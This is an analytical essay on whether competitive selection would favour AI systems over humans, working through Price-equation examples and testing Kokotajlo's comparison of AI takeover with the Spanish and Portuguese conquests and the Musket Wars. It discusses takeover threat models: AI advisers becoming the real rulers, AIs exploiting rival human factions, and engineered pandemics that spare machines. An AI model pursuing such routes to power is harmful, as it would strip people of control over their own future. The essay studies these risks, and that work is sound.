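# Would Competition Select AI Systems over Humans? The Argument and Its Military Precedents

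## How competition selects, and the argument about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that competition will favour AI systems over humans. They draw on history, in which groups with better technology and stronger armies have often displaced their neighbours, and on evolutionary biology, which explains how one variety can replace another without anyone intending it. They predict that firms and states that hand their work and decisions to capable machines will outgrow those that do not, and that humans will end up with little of what they now hold. The best-known version of the argument is Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Judging the argument requires asking what competition selects, who does the selecting, what happens to the losers, and whether anyone can stay out of the competition.

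The idea predates the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution, Butler had obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony and had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper. In the letter, he traced the growth of machinery from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and asked what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth. He answered that machines would, and that people were giving them more power and more capacity to regulate themselves every day.

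Butler expected machines to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, not to wipe them out. He thought people would probably live better that way than in their present wild state. Because machines need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, he reasoned that "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly." But this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought people would gladly help them do. He closed by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. The letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant.

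The analogy with livestock is weaker than Butler suggested. Farmers depend on sheep, which protects the flock but not any particular sheep. Butler saw this problem and replied that machines cannot eat us, which is true but leaves open what else they might do with us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) introduces a mathematical model with Butler's sentence and reaches a much more conditional answer.

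Butler also wrote that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. If he was right, the machines that multiplied in his day were the ones that served somebody, and anyone who argues that competition would select AI systems over humans has to explain why usefulness to people would stop deciding which machines spread.

### What selection requires

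Selection is a change in the make-up of a population caused by some variants multiplying or surviving more than others. Fitness is the rate at which a variant multiplies or persists. Neither term implies that a variant is good, so a computer virus that spreads quickly counts as fit.

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: the members of a population vary, different variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and the offspring of a fast-multiplying parent tend to inherit its fast rate. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance, so it could work through culture as well as genes. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, although it takes nothing from the other.

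AI models meet these conditions fairly well. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers post models for others to download and modify. Developers also post their modified versions, so the models form family trees. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over five generations, though only two of its eighteen immediate children had offspring. Each tree contains what one might call a lineage, a set of AI systems that share inherited weights, a training recipe or a policy.

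Models from the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random, but two siblings tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to models mutating quickly and in a consistent direction. They measured resemblance from the labels and documentation that developers attach to each model, which gives good evidence that models inherit licences, languages and tasks, but rather indirect evidence that they inherit behaviour such as honesty or caution.

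Darwin's theory can still apply to AI even though people chose most of those changes. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out that selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, although selection then explains less of the outcome. He also treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to biological theory, though it may matter a great deal to the people who hope to do the choosing.

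### The Price equation

The biologist George Price found a compact way to write down what selection does to an average. In its simple form, which assumes that offspring copy their parents exactly, the equation is:

change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

The covariance measures how far fitness and the trait rise together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

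Suppose a population of AI agents makes purchases for its users, and half the agents ask a human before spending. Over one cycle of deployment, agents that ask leave 1.0 copies on average and agents that don't leave 1.2, perhaps because customers dislike waiting. If asking is scored as 1 and not asking as 0, the average trait is 0.5 and the average fitness is 1.1. The average of trait times fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 × 1 = 0.5, because agents that don't ask contribute zero. The product of the two averages is 0.55, so the covariance is −0.05. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.1 gives a change of −0.045, so the share of agents that ask falls from 50% to 45.5%. After ten cycles the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.2¹⁰), or about 14%.

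No agent in this example wants to spread, and none changes its behaviour. The customers did the selecting, probably without noticing.

The full Price equation also has a term for systematic differences between parents and offspring, which *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls transmission. Without retraining, there would be 60 non-asking agents for every 50 that ask. If developers retrain one in twelve of the new non-asking copies to ask, 5 of those 60 switch, leaving 55 of each. Selection is as strong as before, but each type's share stays at 50% for as long as the retraining continues. Godfrey-Smith uses cases like this to show that Lewontin's conditions do not strictly guarantee change. In one, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, wealth runs in families and the wealthy have more children, but children tend to be a little poorer than their parents, so average wealth stays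 the same.

For AI this term could be large, since developers can rewrite a model between generations, which parents cannot do with a child. It can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection alone with systems that pass on what they have learned and systems that search for improvements to themselves. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. Inherited learning removes that delay, and self-directed search adapts faster still when learning works well enough. But if the measure that guides the search is wrong, more search brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner.

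The equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing until someone supplies the fitnesses. Some critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals. Gardner replies that this is useful to anyone who does not yet know what winning consists of. That seems fair, but the interesting claim in the example above is the figure of 1.2, which only evidence about real customers could support.

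### Relative and absolute loss

The agents that ask lost most of their share in ten cycles, but their number stayed the same because each left exactly one copy. Price's equation tracks shares and averages, and a group's share can fall while its numbers hold steady or even grow.

The same is true of economies. If one group starts with 1% of an economy and grows 10% a year while the other grows 3%, the faster group holds about 21% of the total after 50 years and 88% after 100. Over that century the slower group becomes about nineteen times as rich. The difference in growth rates doesn't by itself make its members poorer, though they may mind their loss of standing very much and may lose elections and wars because of it.

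Leaving violence aside, the slower group shrinks only if both groups need a resource that is fixed. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, illustrated this with what he called a very odd savings bank. It has two depositors and pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what he holds. In time the depositor on 2.01% has all the money and the other has none. The tiny difference in interest decides who wins, but the confiscation is what ruins the loser. Without it both would grow rich for ever. (It would also take a while. From an equal start, the poorer depositor needs about 47,000 years to fall to 1% of the total.)

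In biology, the confiscation stands for limits on food and shelter. Hardin's principle is that complete competitors cannot coexist. If two species live in the same place and in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other eventually dies out unless it starts to live differently. Hardin thought that businessmen understood this without knowing the theory, since they sell a slightly different product, form cartels or lobby for laws that restrain their rivals. Governments, in turn, pass anti-monopoly laws to keep competition from ending in monopoly.

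The principle is hard to test, as Hardin admitted. When two similar species coexist, an ecologist concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way, so no observation by itself counts against the principle. In controlled experiments lasting more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always disappeared, but not always the same one.

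Much therefore depends on how far humans and AI need the same things. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have considered a future in which AI replaces human labour and multiplies so fast that people can no longer afford basic necessities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) connects this possibility with the worry that humans might by then be too weak to defend their property. In that case, people would be worse off in absolute terms, not only relative to AI. The likelihood of this outcome depends on whether land, energy and materials grow scarce faster than AI makes goods cheap, and on whether people still own any of those resources.

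### Three levels of competition

The claim that AI will outcompete humans conflates three levels of competition, and winning at one level does not imply winning at the next. AI variants compete with one another for users and computing power. Firms and states that use AI to different degrees compete for customers, territory and security. AIs may also compete with humans for jobs, control over decisions, or land and electricity.

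Biologists have many examples of selection at one level working against selection at another. Lewontin treats a tumour as selection among cells, in which the fastest-dividing cells crowd out normal tissue and harm the body. He also describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle multiplies faster than the normal one inside the organism, but a fungus that carries only the abnormal kind dies.

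The same thing could happen to the purchasing agents if they were split between two firms with 100 agents each. In the cautious firm, 80 agents ask before spending, compared with 20 in the hasty firm. Within each firm, the agents that don't ask still multiply 1.2 times as fast as those that do. But the cautious firm makes fewer expensive mistakes and expands, so all its agents leave 1.5 times as many copies as they otherwise would.

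| | Asking agents before | Asking agents after | All agents after | Share that ask, before | Share that ask, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious firm | 80 | 120 | 156 | 80% | 76.9% |
| Hasty firm | 20 | 20 | 116 | 20% | 17.2% |
| Both together | 100 | 140 | 272 | 50% | 51.5% |

Asking declined in both firms but rose overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The Price equation splits the overall change into selection between the firms, which added 4.4 percentage points, and selection within them, which subtracted 2.9. Gardner notes that there is no general reason to expect either part to be larger.

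The reversal may not last. If the two firms kept those growth rates and never exchanged agents, the overall share would peak at 53% in the third cycle and drop below half in the seventh, because by then nearly all the agents would belong to the cautious firm, where asking is becoming less common. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats*, a theoretical study of microbes, avoids this decline in its model by pooling the groups after each round of growth and dividing the population into new groups. It is unclear whether anything in the AI industry has the same effect.

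Laboratory experiments show that selection within groups can conflict with selection between groups, but they do not show that cooperators always prevail. In *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, bacteria that helped their colony to swarm lost share to freeloaders inside each mixed colony, although swarming benefited the colony as a whole. *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation* reports that in one team's artificial groups of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, cooperators increased overall even though their share fell within each group. It also reports that another team looked for this effect in small colonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and found no sign of it.

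A firm that replaces its staff with AI may well bankrupt one that keeps its staff, but this would not show that humanity loses, because the winning firm's owners and customers are, so far, people. Carlsmith (2025), in a talk on whether goodness can compete, separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a guard for a child, the guard does the work, the parent directs it out of concern for the child, and the child benefits. Carlsmith expects human labour to lose almost completely to AI in the long run. He does not think it follows that human values lose, since AIs might compete on people's behalf, though he calls that picture strange and doubts that it removes every problem. Two people could therefore accept the same forecast and draw opposite conclusions if one cares mainly about wages and the other mainly about who steers the future.

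Those who expect the arrangement to fail usually point to human dependence on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* describes firms that adopt AI managers because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage, and that then need still more AI to keep up with the pace the managers set. Switching the systems off would cut off people's livelihoods, and removing them from the armed forces would endanger the country. Butler rested his hopes on the machines' need for us, but in this account most of the dependence is ours.

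### The premises, and three kinds of displacement

With the levels apart, the whole argument looks something like this:

1. AI systems vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates, so selection acts on them.
2. The traits that spread fastest include selfish ones, in the biological sense of spreading one's own traits at others' expense, with or without any intention to do so.
3. Firms and states that hand more of their work and decisions to AI gain on those that hand over less.
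4. No firm or state can stay out at a bearable cost, and agreements to slow down do not hold.
5. Humans come to depend on AI systems, while the systems depend less and less on humans.
6. AIs and humans need some of the same limited resources, so that what AIs gain humans eventually lose.

Therefore, AI systems displace humans.

History ought to be most useful for judging premise 4, the claim that nobody can stay out. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe for the view that economic and military competition constrains outcomes on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a time to make uncompetitive choices. Carlsmith would ask what kind of race it is. If every party would rather stop an arms race, the remedy is a credible agreement, however hard that is to reach. But a rival that values expansion for its own sake has no reason to sign one, and a party that shows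 it restraint will lose.

The conclusion is ambiguous, because displacement can mean a loss of power, a loss of relative share or a decline in numbers. Butler's well-kept humans have lost only power. The group that grows 3% a year has lost relative share while getting richer. Hardin's poorer depositor has lost money in absolute terms, and when food runs out, the equivalent loss is a decline in numbers.

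These outcomes depend on different premises. A loss of relative share follows from the advantage of delegating to AI and the difficulty of staying out (3 and 4). A lasting loss of power also requires one-sided dependence (5), because otherwise people could take back the decisions they had delegated. A decline in human numbers further requires either a fixed resource (6) or an attack. None of these outcomes requires selfish traits (2). An economy full of aligned AI systems, meaning systems that act in ways that serve the humans concerned, could still leave people with a small share of the work and little practice in running things. Selfish traits would change how the systems use the position they gain.

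Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, which they think could occur while people survive and even prosper. They add that evidence for one step towards such an outcome does not automatically support the other steps. A conquest that deposed a ruling class is a precedent for humans losing power. It supports a forecast that the human population will fall only if the conquered population also fell, for a reason that could apply again.

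## The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century

Between 1510 and 1533, small forces from Spain and Portugal took the capitals of the two largest empires in the Americas and several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés commanded in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in Asia. In a 2020 blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the three conquests are precedents for a takeover by AI, because small groups with a modest advantage defeated far larger numbers of people. Historians dispute parts of that description, including who was responsible for the victories.

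### The three campaigns

Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which the Mexica people ruled from Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000. *Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts the empire's population at about 6 million, while *Indigenous Assistance in the Establishment of Portuguese Power in Asia* (Scammell, 1980) puts it at 27 million.

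On the way inland, Cortés fought the city-state of Tlaxcala and then allied with it. He entered the capital, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried for some months to rule through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him. He marched to the coast, defeated the force and enlisted the survivors. In the summer of 1520, the city's people rose against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died, and Cortés fought his way out with heavy losses.

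Cortés returned in May 1521 to besiege Tenochtitlan, which fell in August. Kokotajlo, who took his figures from Wikipedia, puts the attacking force at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, with 16 cannon and 13 boats. They faced 80,000 to 300,000 defenders with 400 boats. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook chapter, puts the number of Indigenous warriors on Cortés's side at 75,000. Even by that lower count, about one attacker in 76 was Spanish.

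Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 men and 67 horses. An epidemic had killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir some years earlier, and two of the emperor's other sons had then fought a civil war. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet the Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca because, according to Macmillan's textbook, he was curious about them. They ambushed him, extorted an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him. Some Inca generals helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco, and he ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

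Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia from 1509 to 1515, aimed instead to hold the ports through which Indian Ocean trade passed and to keep competitors out. Portugal had about 1.5 million people and no hope of ruling India. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, usually with about a thousand Europeans. His opponents had steel and gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannon than he did.

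It is harder to say how many opponents he faced. *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (De Jesus, 2021) examines the defence of Cochin in 1504, where some Portuguese chroniclers wrote of 80,000 attackers. The real number was at most about 5,000, against some 130 Portuguese and a small local army. The defenders were still heavily outnumbered, but an argument that relies on such ratios has to allow for exaggeration, since most of the figures come from Europeans.

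### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. On that view, it would have to start under a great power's control or grow faster than the rest of the world for some time.

He looks for something the three conquerors shared, because one astonishing conqueror might be a genius or lucky, but three came from the same peninsula within a generation. Better technology is part of the answer, but he doubts that it was enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

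He guesses that those warriors would have lacked strategic and diplomatic cunning. He attributes the Europeans' cunning more to practice than to talent. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. If he is right, methods of conquest passed from one expedition to the next, which is a form of inheritance in Lewontin's sense.

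He then lists advantages the conquerors lacked. They had a tiny fraction of the resources of the societies they attacked, and Cortés at least knew very little about the place he was invading. They were also divided. Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of his conquest, and Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

Kokotajlo infers from these conquests that an AI could win with better software and somewhat better judgement, without miraculous weapons or the power to persuade anyone of anything, and that several AIs could win even while competing fiercely with one another. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, only one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, but by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to suppress the rest.

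He concludes only that a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people suppose. A few real cases could support that conclusion, but only if the conquerors won for the reasons he gives.

### Steel, horses and guns

Guns played a fairly small part in the conquest of the Americas. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), in a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), explains that cannon were few and hard to move without roads, and that powder got too wet to fire. The harquebus, an early gun, was so heavy that it needed a tripod, and a man carrying one could expect to fire at most one shot before he had to use it as a club.

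The Spaniards' steel swords were longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mexico, and longer and sharper than the clubs and copper-tipped axes of the Andes. A Spaniard with a sword could fight for hours, kill many people and come away with only flesh wounds. Restall values the sword above a horse, a gun and a mastiff combined, but World History Encyclopedia calls armoured cavalry the most devastating of the Spaniards' weapons.

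Whether the Spaniards' military advantage was modest depends on the comparison. The Mexica killed hundreds of Spaniards, so the advantage was hardly overwhelming. But Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, call the contest in Mexico and Peru deeply unequal. They think that even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies cut off from the technology of the rest of the world, and that Pizarro's 168 men could never have brought down the Mughal empire in India. One of Kokotajlo's readers quoted a military historian who thinks a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages, if it could have crossed the Atlantic.

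If they are right, the American cases are weak evidence about an AI that is only slightly ahead of other AIs, which is one of the situations Kokotajlo wants to cover. People who already use nearly the same technology are not isolated in the way the Incas were. Even the Incas began to catch up. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books, mentions Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder for them.

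In Asia the gap was much narrower from the start. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over other civilisations before the end of the eighteenth century. He is attacking the belief that Darwinian military competition in Europe had given its armies better technology, tactics and institutions than anyone else's. In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he points out that the innovations that transformed war in Europe were missing from European expeditions overseas. Small bands fought abroad, not massed ranks of musketeers. He explains their success by local allies, by disease in the Americas, by command of the sea, which he thinks Europeans won by default, and by their habit of deferring to strong Asian and African states. (European armies did pull far ahead later, mostly after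 industrialisation.)

De Jesus agrees with much of this and corrects some of it. Portuguese ships were better armed, and at Diu in 1509 they used broadside guns to defeat an Egyptian fleet. Albuquerque also trained mixed formations of pikemen and gunners on a model from the Italian wars, and in 1512 he used them to retake a fort near Goa. So Sharman is wrong to say that Europeans fought almost entirely differently abroad. But the Portuguese were seldom strong far from their ships. In 1547 a later governor chased a retreating Gujarati army inland, but he suspected a trap and ordered his men back to the landing place, where the Gujaratis chose not to follow.

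Portugal's technical lead in Asia did not last. The Chinese seized Portuguese guns, copied them and used the copies when they defeated a Portuguese fleet in 1522. By 1546 a Portuguese official could identify more than 130 smuggled cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin, all bearing Portugal's coat of arms. Asian societies that were behind in weapons could often stay in the competition by copying their rivals.

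### Smallpox

Several readers objected that Kokotajlo had barely mentioned disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, apparently with the force that had come to arrest Cortés, and struck Tenochtitlan between his flight and his return. In Peru it arrived before the Spaniards and seems to have killed Huayna Capac and led to the civil war. Most of the Spaniards were immune because they had been exposed to it before. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise on why Cortés won, judges European viruses at least as significant as military technology.

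Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque won without any help from epidemics. He added that even if disease cut the strength of the Aztecs and Incas by 90%, a force that appeared to have beaten a region 10,000 times its size had still beaten one 1,000 times its size, which is remarkable.

His main critic argued that a country that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength. Its chain of command collapses, its fields go untended and many of the survivors are sick or blind, so there is hardly a state left to conquer. The critic added that Albuquerque took trading ports rather than civilisations, and that history contains plenty of successful military campaigns.

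Kokotajlo answered that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. He also thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to 50% than to 90%. The Black Death killed on a similar scale in Europe, and he predicted, without having looked into it, that no small band of adventurers had taken over a kingdom as a result.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disease was enough to bring down an empire, but it doesn't answer the claim that the conquerors needed disease to win. Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the three main causes, and thinks the expeditions of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one had been missing. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés had found allies and seized the emperor before smallpox arrived, but the Mexica had also driven him out of their capital by the time smallpox struck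 it.

Kokotajlo at one point added a caveat to his post, limiting the lesson to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long history books. Judging by its title, one of them was by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s. Dyck describes recent scholarship on the conquest largely as an effort to move away from Prescott, whose heroes were a few brave and resourceful Europeans.

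The critic's point about ports seems right to me about scale but not about method. Albuquerque's conquests show that a small force can take and hold valuable positions without help from disease, but not that it can take over a large society.

### Allies and civil war

Cortés largely joined a war that was already under way. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, writes that the Aztec empire could not have fallen as it did without Indigenous allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala. They supplied tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a safe place to retreat to. Tlaxcala had never belonged to the empire and had held it off for decades, though Kokotajlo calls it a city that was thinking about rebelling. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians in Dyck's review, prefers to speak of the conquest of Tenochtitlan rather than of Mexico, and sees it as the end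 of a larger war among Mesoamericans. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often sought out the Spaniards.

Local people also helped the conquerors elsewhere, if less dramatically. Thousands of Cañari warriors marched with the Spaniards in the north of the Inca empire. At Goa, Albuquerque's recruits ranged from mercenaries and war elephants to dancing girls. Scammell thinks that European success came very largely from exploiting local divisions and securing local help.

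HistoryNet's review of a later book by Restall describes Cortés as bumbling through a culture he did not understand and controlling nothing and no one. On this account, he owed his victories to other captains, smallpox and thousands of Indigenous fighters, which counts against the idea that the conquerors won by cunning.

Kokotajlo could accept much of this. He stresses the allies himself, and a newcomer that wins because local factions find it useful has still won. He also asks why the Spaniards ended up in control when they were as divided as the people they fought. Carballo's answer does not require the Spaniards to have been especially clever. In central Mexico, a dominant city taxed its subjects and mostly left their politics, religion and trade alone. The Tlaxcaltecs understood this system and had reason to expect something similar after a victory, but Spain was beginning to build an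 empire that ruled directly.

Indigenous leaders therefore did much of the selecting in these wars. They decided which foreigners would prosper without knowing what those foreigners would do once the two sides no longer shared an enemy.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had picked only successes. He replied that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and that there was no region comparable to the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have tried and failed. But Restall states that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. His examples are Francisco de Montejo's early attempts on Yucatán, the first campaigns in the northern mountains of Oaxaca, and a journey into the Amazon by Francisco de Orellana and one of Pizarro's brothers.

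Dyck describes another failure. In 1534 Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, set out from Guatemala to seize the north of the Inca empire. Many of his Indigenous followers died in the snow as he crossed the Andes, and when he got through he found that a rival Spaniard had already founded a city at Quito. Kokotajlo says that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, and could not take it.

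The two sides are partly counting different things. The Spanish attempted to conquer two great American empires and succeeded both times, but most of their expeditions failed, though a few of these failures, like Alvarado's, were partly caused by other Spaniards. The record against empires is also weaker if it includes Asia, where the Portuguese lost to China and never seriously tried to conquer the large Indian states.

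The failures substantially lower the estimated odds that any single attempt will succeed. They are less reassuring to someone who worries that many AI systems will make many attempts, because one success could be enough, as it was for the Spaniards at Tenochtitlan.

The historian Alistair Hennessy observes that the centralised Aztec and Inca empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and the peoples of the jungle stayed unconquered for centuries. An invader who captures an emperor can give orders through him, at least for a while, but has to defeat a people with no emperor one band at a time and usually gains less gold by doing so.

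### Lost power and lost lives

The rulers of Mexico lost power in a little over two years. According to Restall, arms were one of the necessary causes, although Indigenous soldiers carried most of them. The population collapsed over a much longer period, mainly from other causes. Some estimates put the fall in the Indigenous population of the Americas at 90% or more and attribute most of it to Old World diseases. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* notes that these epidemics went on for centuries.

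Deaths in the fighting were a small part of this. Estimates for the war against Tenochtitlan range from about 100,000 to 240,000 deaths, including civilians. The higher figure would be 4% of the empire's population if it was 6 million, and less than 1% if it was 27 million. But the effects of conquest and disease can't be cleanly separated, because the Spaniards also enslaved people, forced them to work and drove them from their land, which must have made the epidemics deadlier. Restall adds that many Indigenous communities survived.

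Albuquerque's conquests did not cause a comparable collapse. Asians had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, and most of the rulers he fought kept their kingdoms but lost some ports and some control over trade.

The American conquests are thus a good precedent for a sudden loss of power, but they give little support to the claim that a stronger competitor kills off a weaker one by military force. Kokotajlo's main critic concluded that anyone who wants to learn about AI from Mexico and Peru should think about engineered pandemics, which could kill people without harming machines.

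### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo's basic point holds despite the objections. A newcomer does not need more power than everyone else combined if it can find factions that want its help against one another. The Spaniards quarrelled a great deal among themselves and still conquered, so quarrels among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. A government or company that relied on an AI to defeat a rival could easily repeat the Tlaxcaltecs' mistake of expecting the old rules to apply afterwards.

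Other parts of the comparison apply less well to AI. People today are not isolated from AI technology, since they build it, and they can study and retrain their systems, a kind of control that nobody had over Cortés. They also know the history of the conquests, including what happened to Moctezuma. Kokotajlo has suggested that such knowledge helped Japan in the 1850s, when an American fleet arrived to force the country open. The Dutch had warned the Japanese government that the fleet was coming, and the man in charge kept well away from the visitors. Kokotajlo does not rely heavily on this example, and thinks that Japan's unity may have mattered more.

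The biggest difference is that the conquerors needed local people. They relied on Indigenous soldiers to win, Indigenous farmers to feed them, and porters, cooks, guides and interpreters to travel. Maya workers built Alvarado's ships. After the wars the Spaniards lived on the labour and tribute of their subjects, so they had a reason to want them alive, however badly they treated them. This dependence also gave some subjects bargaining power. Tlaxcala pressed its claim to be a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, while its men kept fighting in Spain's wars from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States.

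An AI that tried to take power while people still ran the power stations and chip factories would be in much the same position as Cortés. It would need human allies, who could refuse, and it would have reason to keep many people alive and working. Kokotajlo's advisers also depend on humans, because they rule through people who obey them. But the Spaniards never managed to do without Indigenous labour altogether, whereas AI systems with capable enough robots might be able to do without human labour.

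## Muskets in New Zealand and guns in Japan

The Asian rulers who copied Portuguese cannon wanted the weapon, so people who would rather not arm are a better test of the claim that nobody can stay out of a competition. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler argues that such people have no good options.

Schmookler imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. All can have peace if all choose it, but if one tribe wants to expand, its neighbours may meet different fates. It may destroy one and take its land, and conquer a second and remake it to serve the conquerors. A third may flee to a remote place, leaving its homeland to the aggressor. A fourth may defend itself successfully, but he thinks it can do so only by becoming more like the tribe that threatens it. The ways of power spread in all four outcomes, which are destruction, absorption,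 withdrawal and imitation.

This is selection among societies. It works partly through survival and partly through copying, and it can produce a result that nobody likes. Schmookler thinks the process works without regard to human welfare, not against it. He compares people who prosper under it to a dairy cow, which lives well until she is worth more as meat. Butler had used much the same comparison to reassure his readers.

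### The Musket Wars

Ngāpuhi, an iwi (tribe) in the far north of New Zealand, lived around the Bay of Islands, the harbour that European ships used most. This gave them a near monopoly on the early gun trade (Hepburn-Roper, 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*).

Ngāpuhi's first attempt to use muskets went badly. RNZ's *The Musket Wars*, a radio history, describes a war party of about 500 Ngāpuhi who set out in 1807 with a handful of the guns. When they stopped for a meal at Moremonui, their rivals Ngāti Whātua ambushed and defeated them with traditional weapons. Two brothers of Hongi Hika, who later became the most famous Ngāpuhi war leader, died there. Muskets were slow to load, and many of those on sale did not fire. Bentley (1997), in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners*, thinks traders sold poor guns partly because the buyers would soon need replacements.

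Muskets gave Ngāpuhi an advantage once they had enough of them. European visitors estimated that Ngāpuhi had about 500 muskets at the Bay of Islands in 1820, and the next year Hongi brought back some 300 more from Sydney. Over the following years he led armies against iwi from Auckland to Rotorua. The people they defeated faced death, slavery or exile.

According to Watters, in *Musket wars*, other iwi tried diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts and flight, and commonly sought weapons when these failed. Keane's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Musket wars*, gives the price of one musket in 1820 as 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. To pay for guns, iwi put more and more of their labour into producing potatoes, pigs, timber and flax for the traders. Custom required men to grow kūmara (sweet potato), but women and slaves could grow potatoes, which left men more time to fight. Some of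 the captives from one campaign then grew the food that paid for guns for the next.

The missionary George Clarke wrote in 1825 that a man would work for many months to get a musket and valued it above everything else he owned. Pole's *Flax/Harakeke*, which quotes Clarke, reports that in 1830 the small island of Kapiti shipped 102 tons of flax to Sydney, worth about 255 muskets. This was about an eighth of the flax New Zealand exported that year.

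Ngāpuhi lost their lead around 1825 as their rivals acquired muskets. By about 1835, according to Pole, nearly every fighting man in most of the North Island had one. Tribes also redesigned their pā, or fortified villages, adding a trench from which defenders could shoot and an outer fence to slow a charge. There were no more easy victories once all the tribes had muskets, according to NZHistory, a government history site. Large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828.

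Hepburn-Roper counts more than 18,000 muskets exported to New Zealand during the 1830s, roughly one for every five or six people in a population of perhaps 100,000. Guns were therefore most plentiful as the wars died down. Equality in weapons was probably not the only reason the fighting declined, since long campaigns had become too great a burden and European diseases were killing many people.

Keane adds that an iwi with enough guns could stop buying them and go back to ordinary production. That was possible because a musket bought in 1825 was still about as good as a neighbour's new one in 1835. A race in a technology that improves every few months has no such stopping point.

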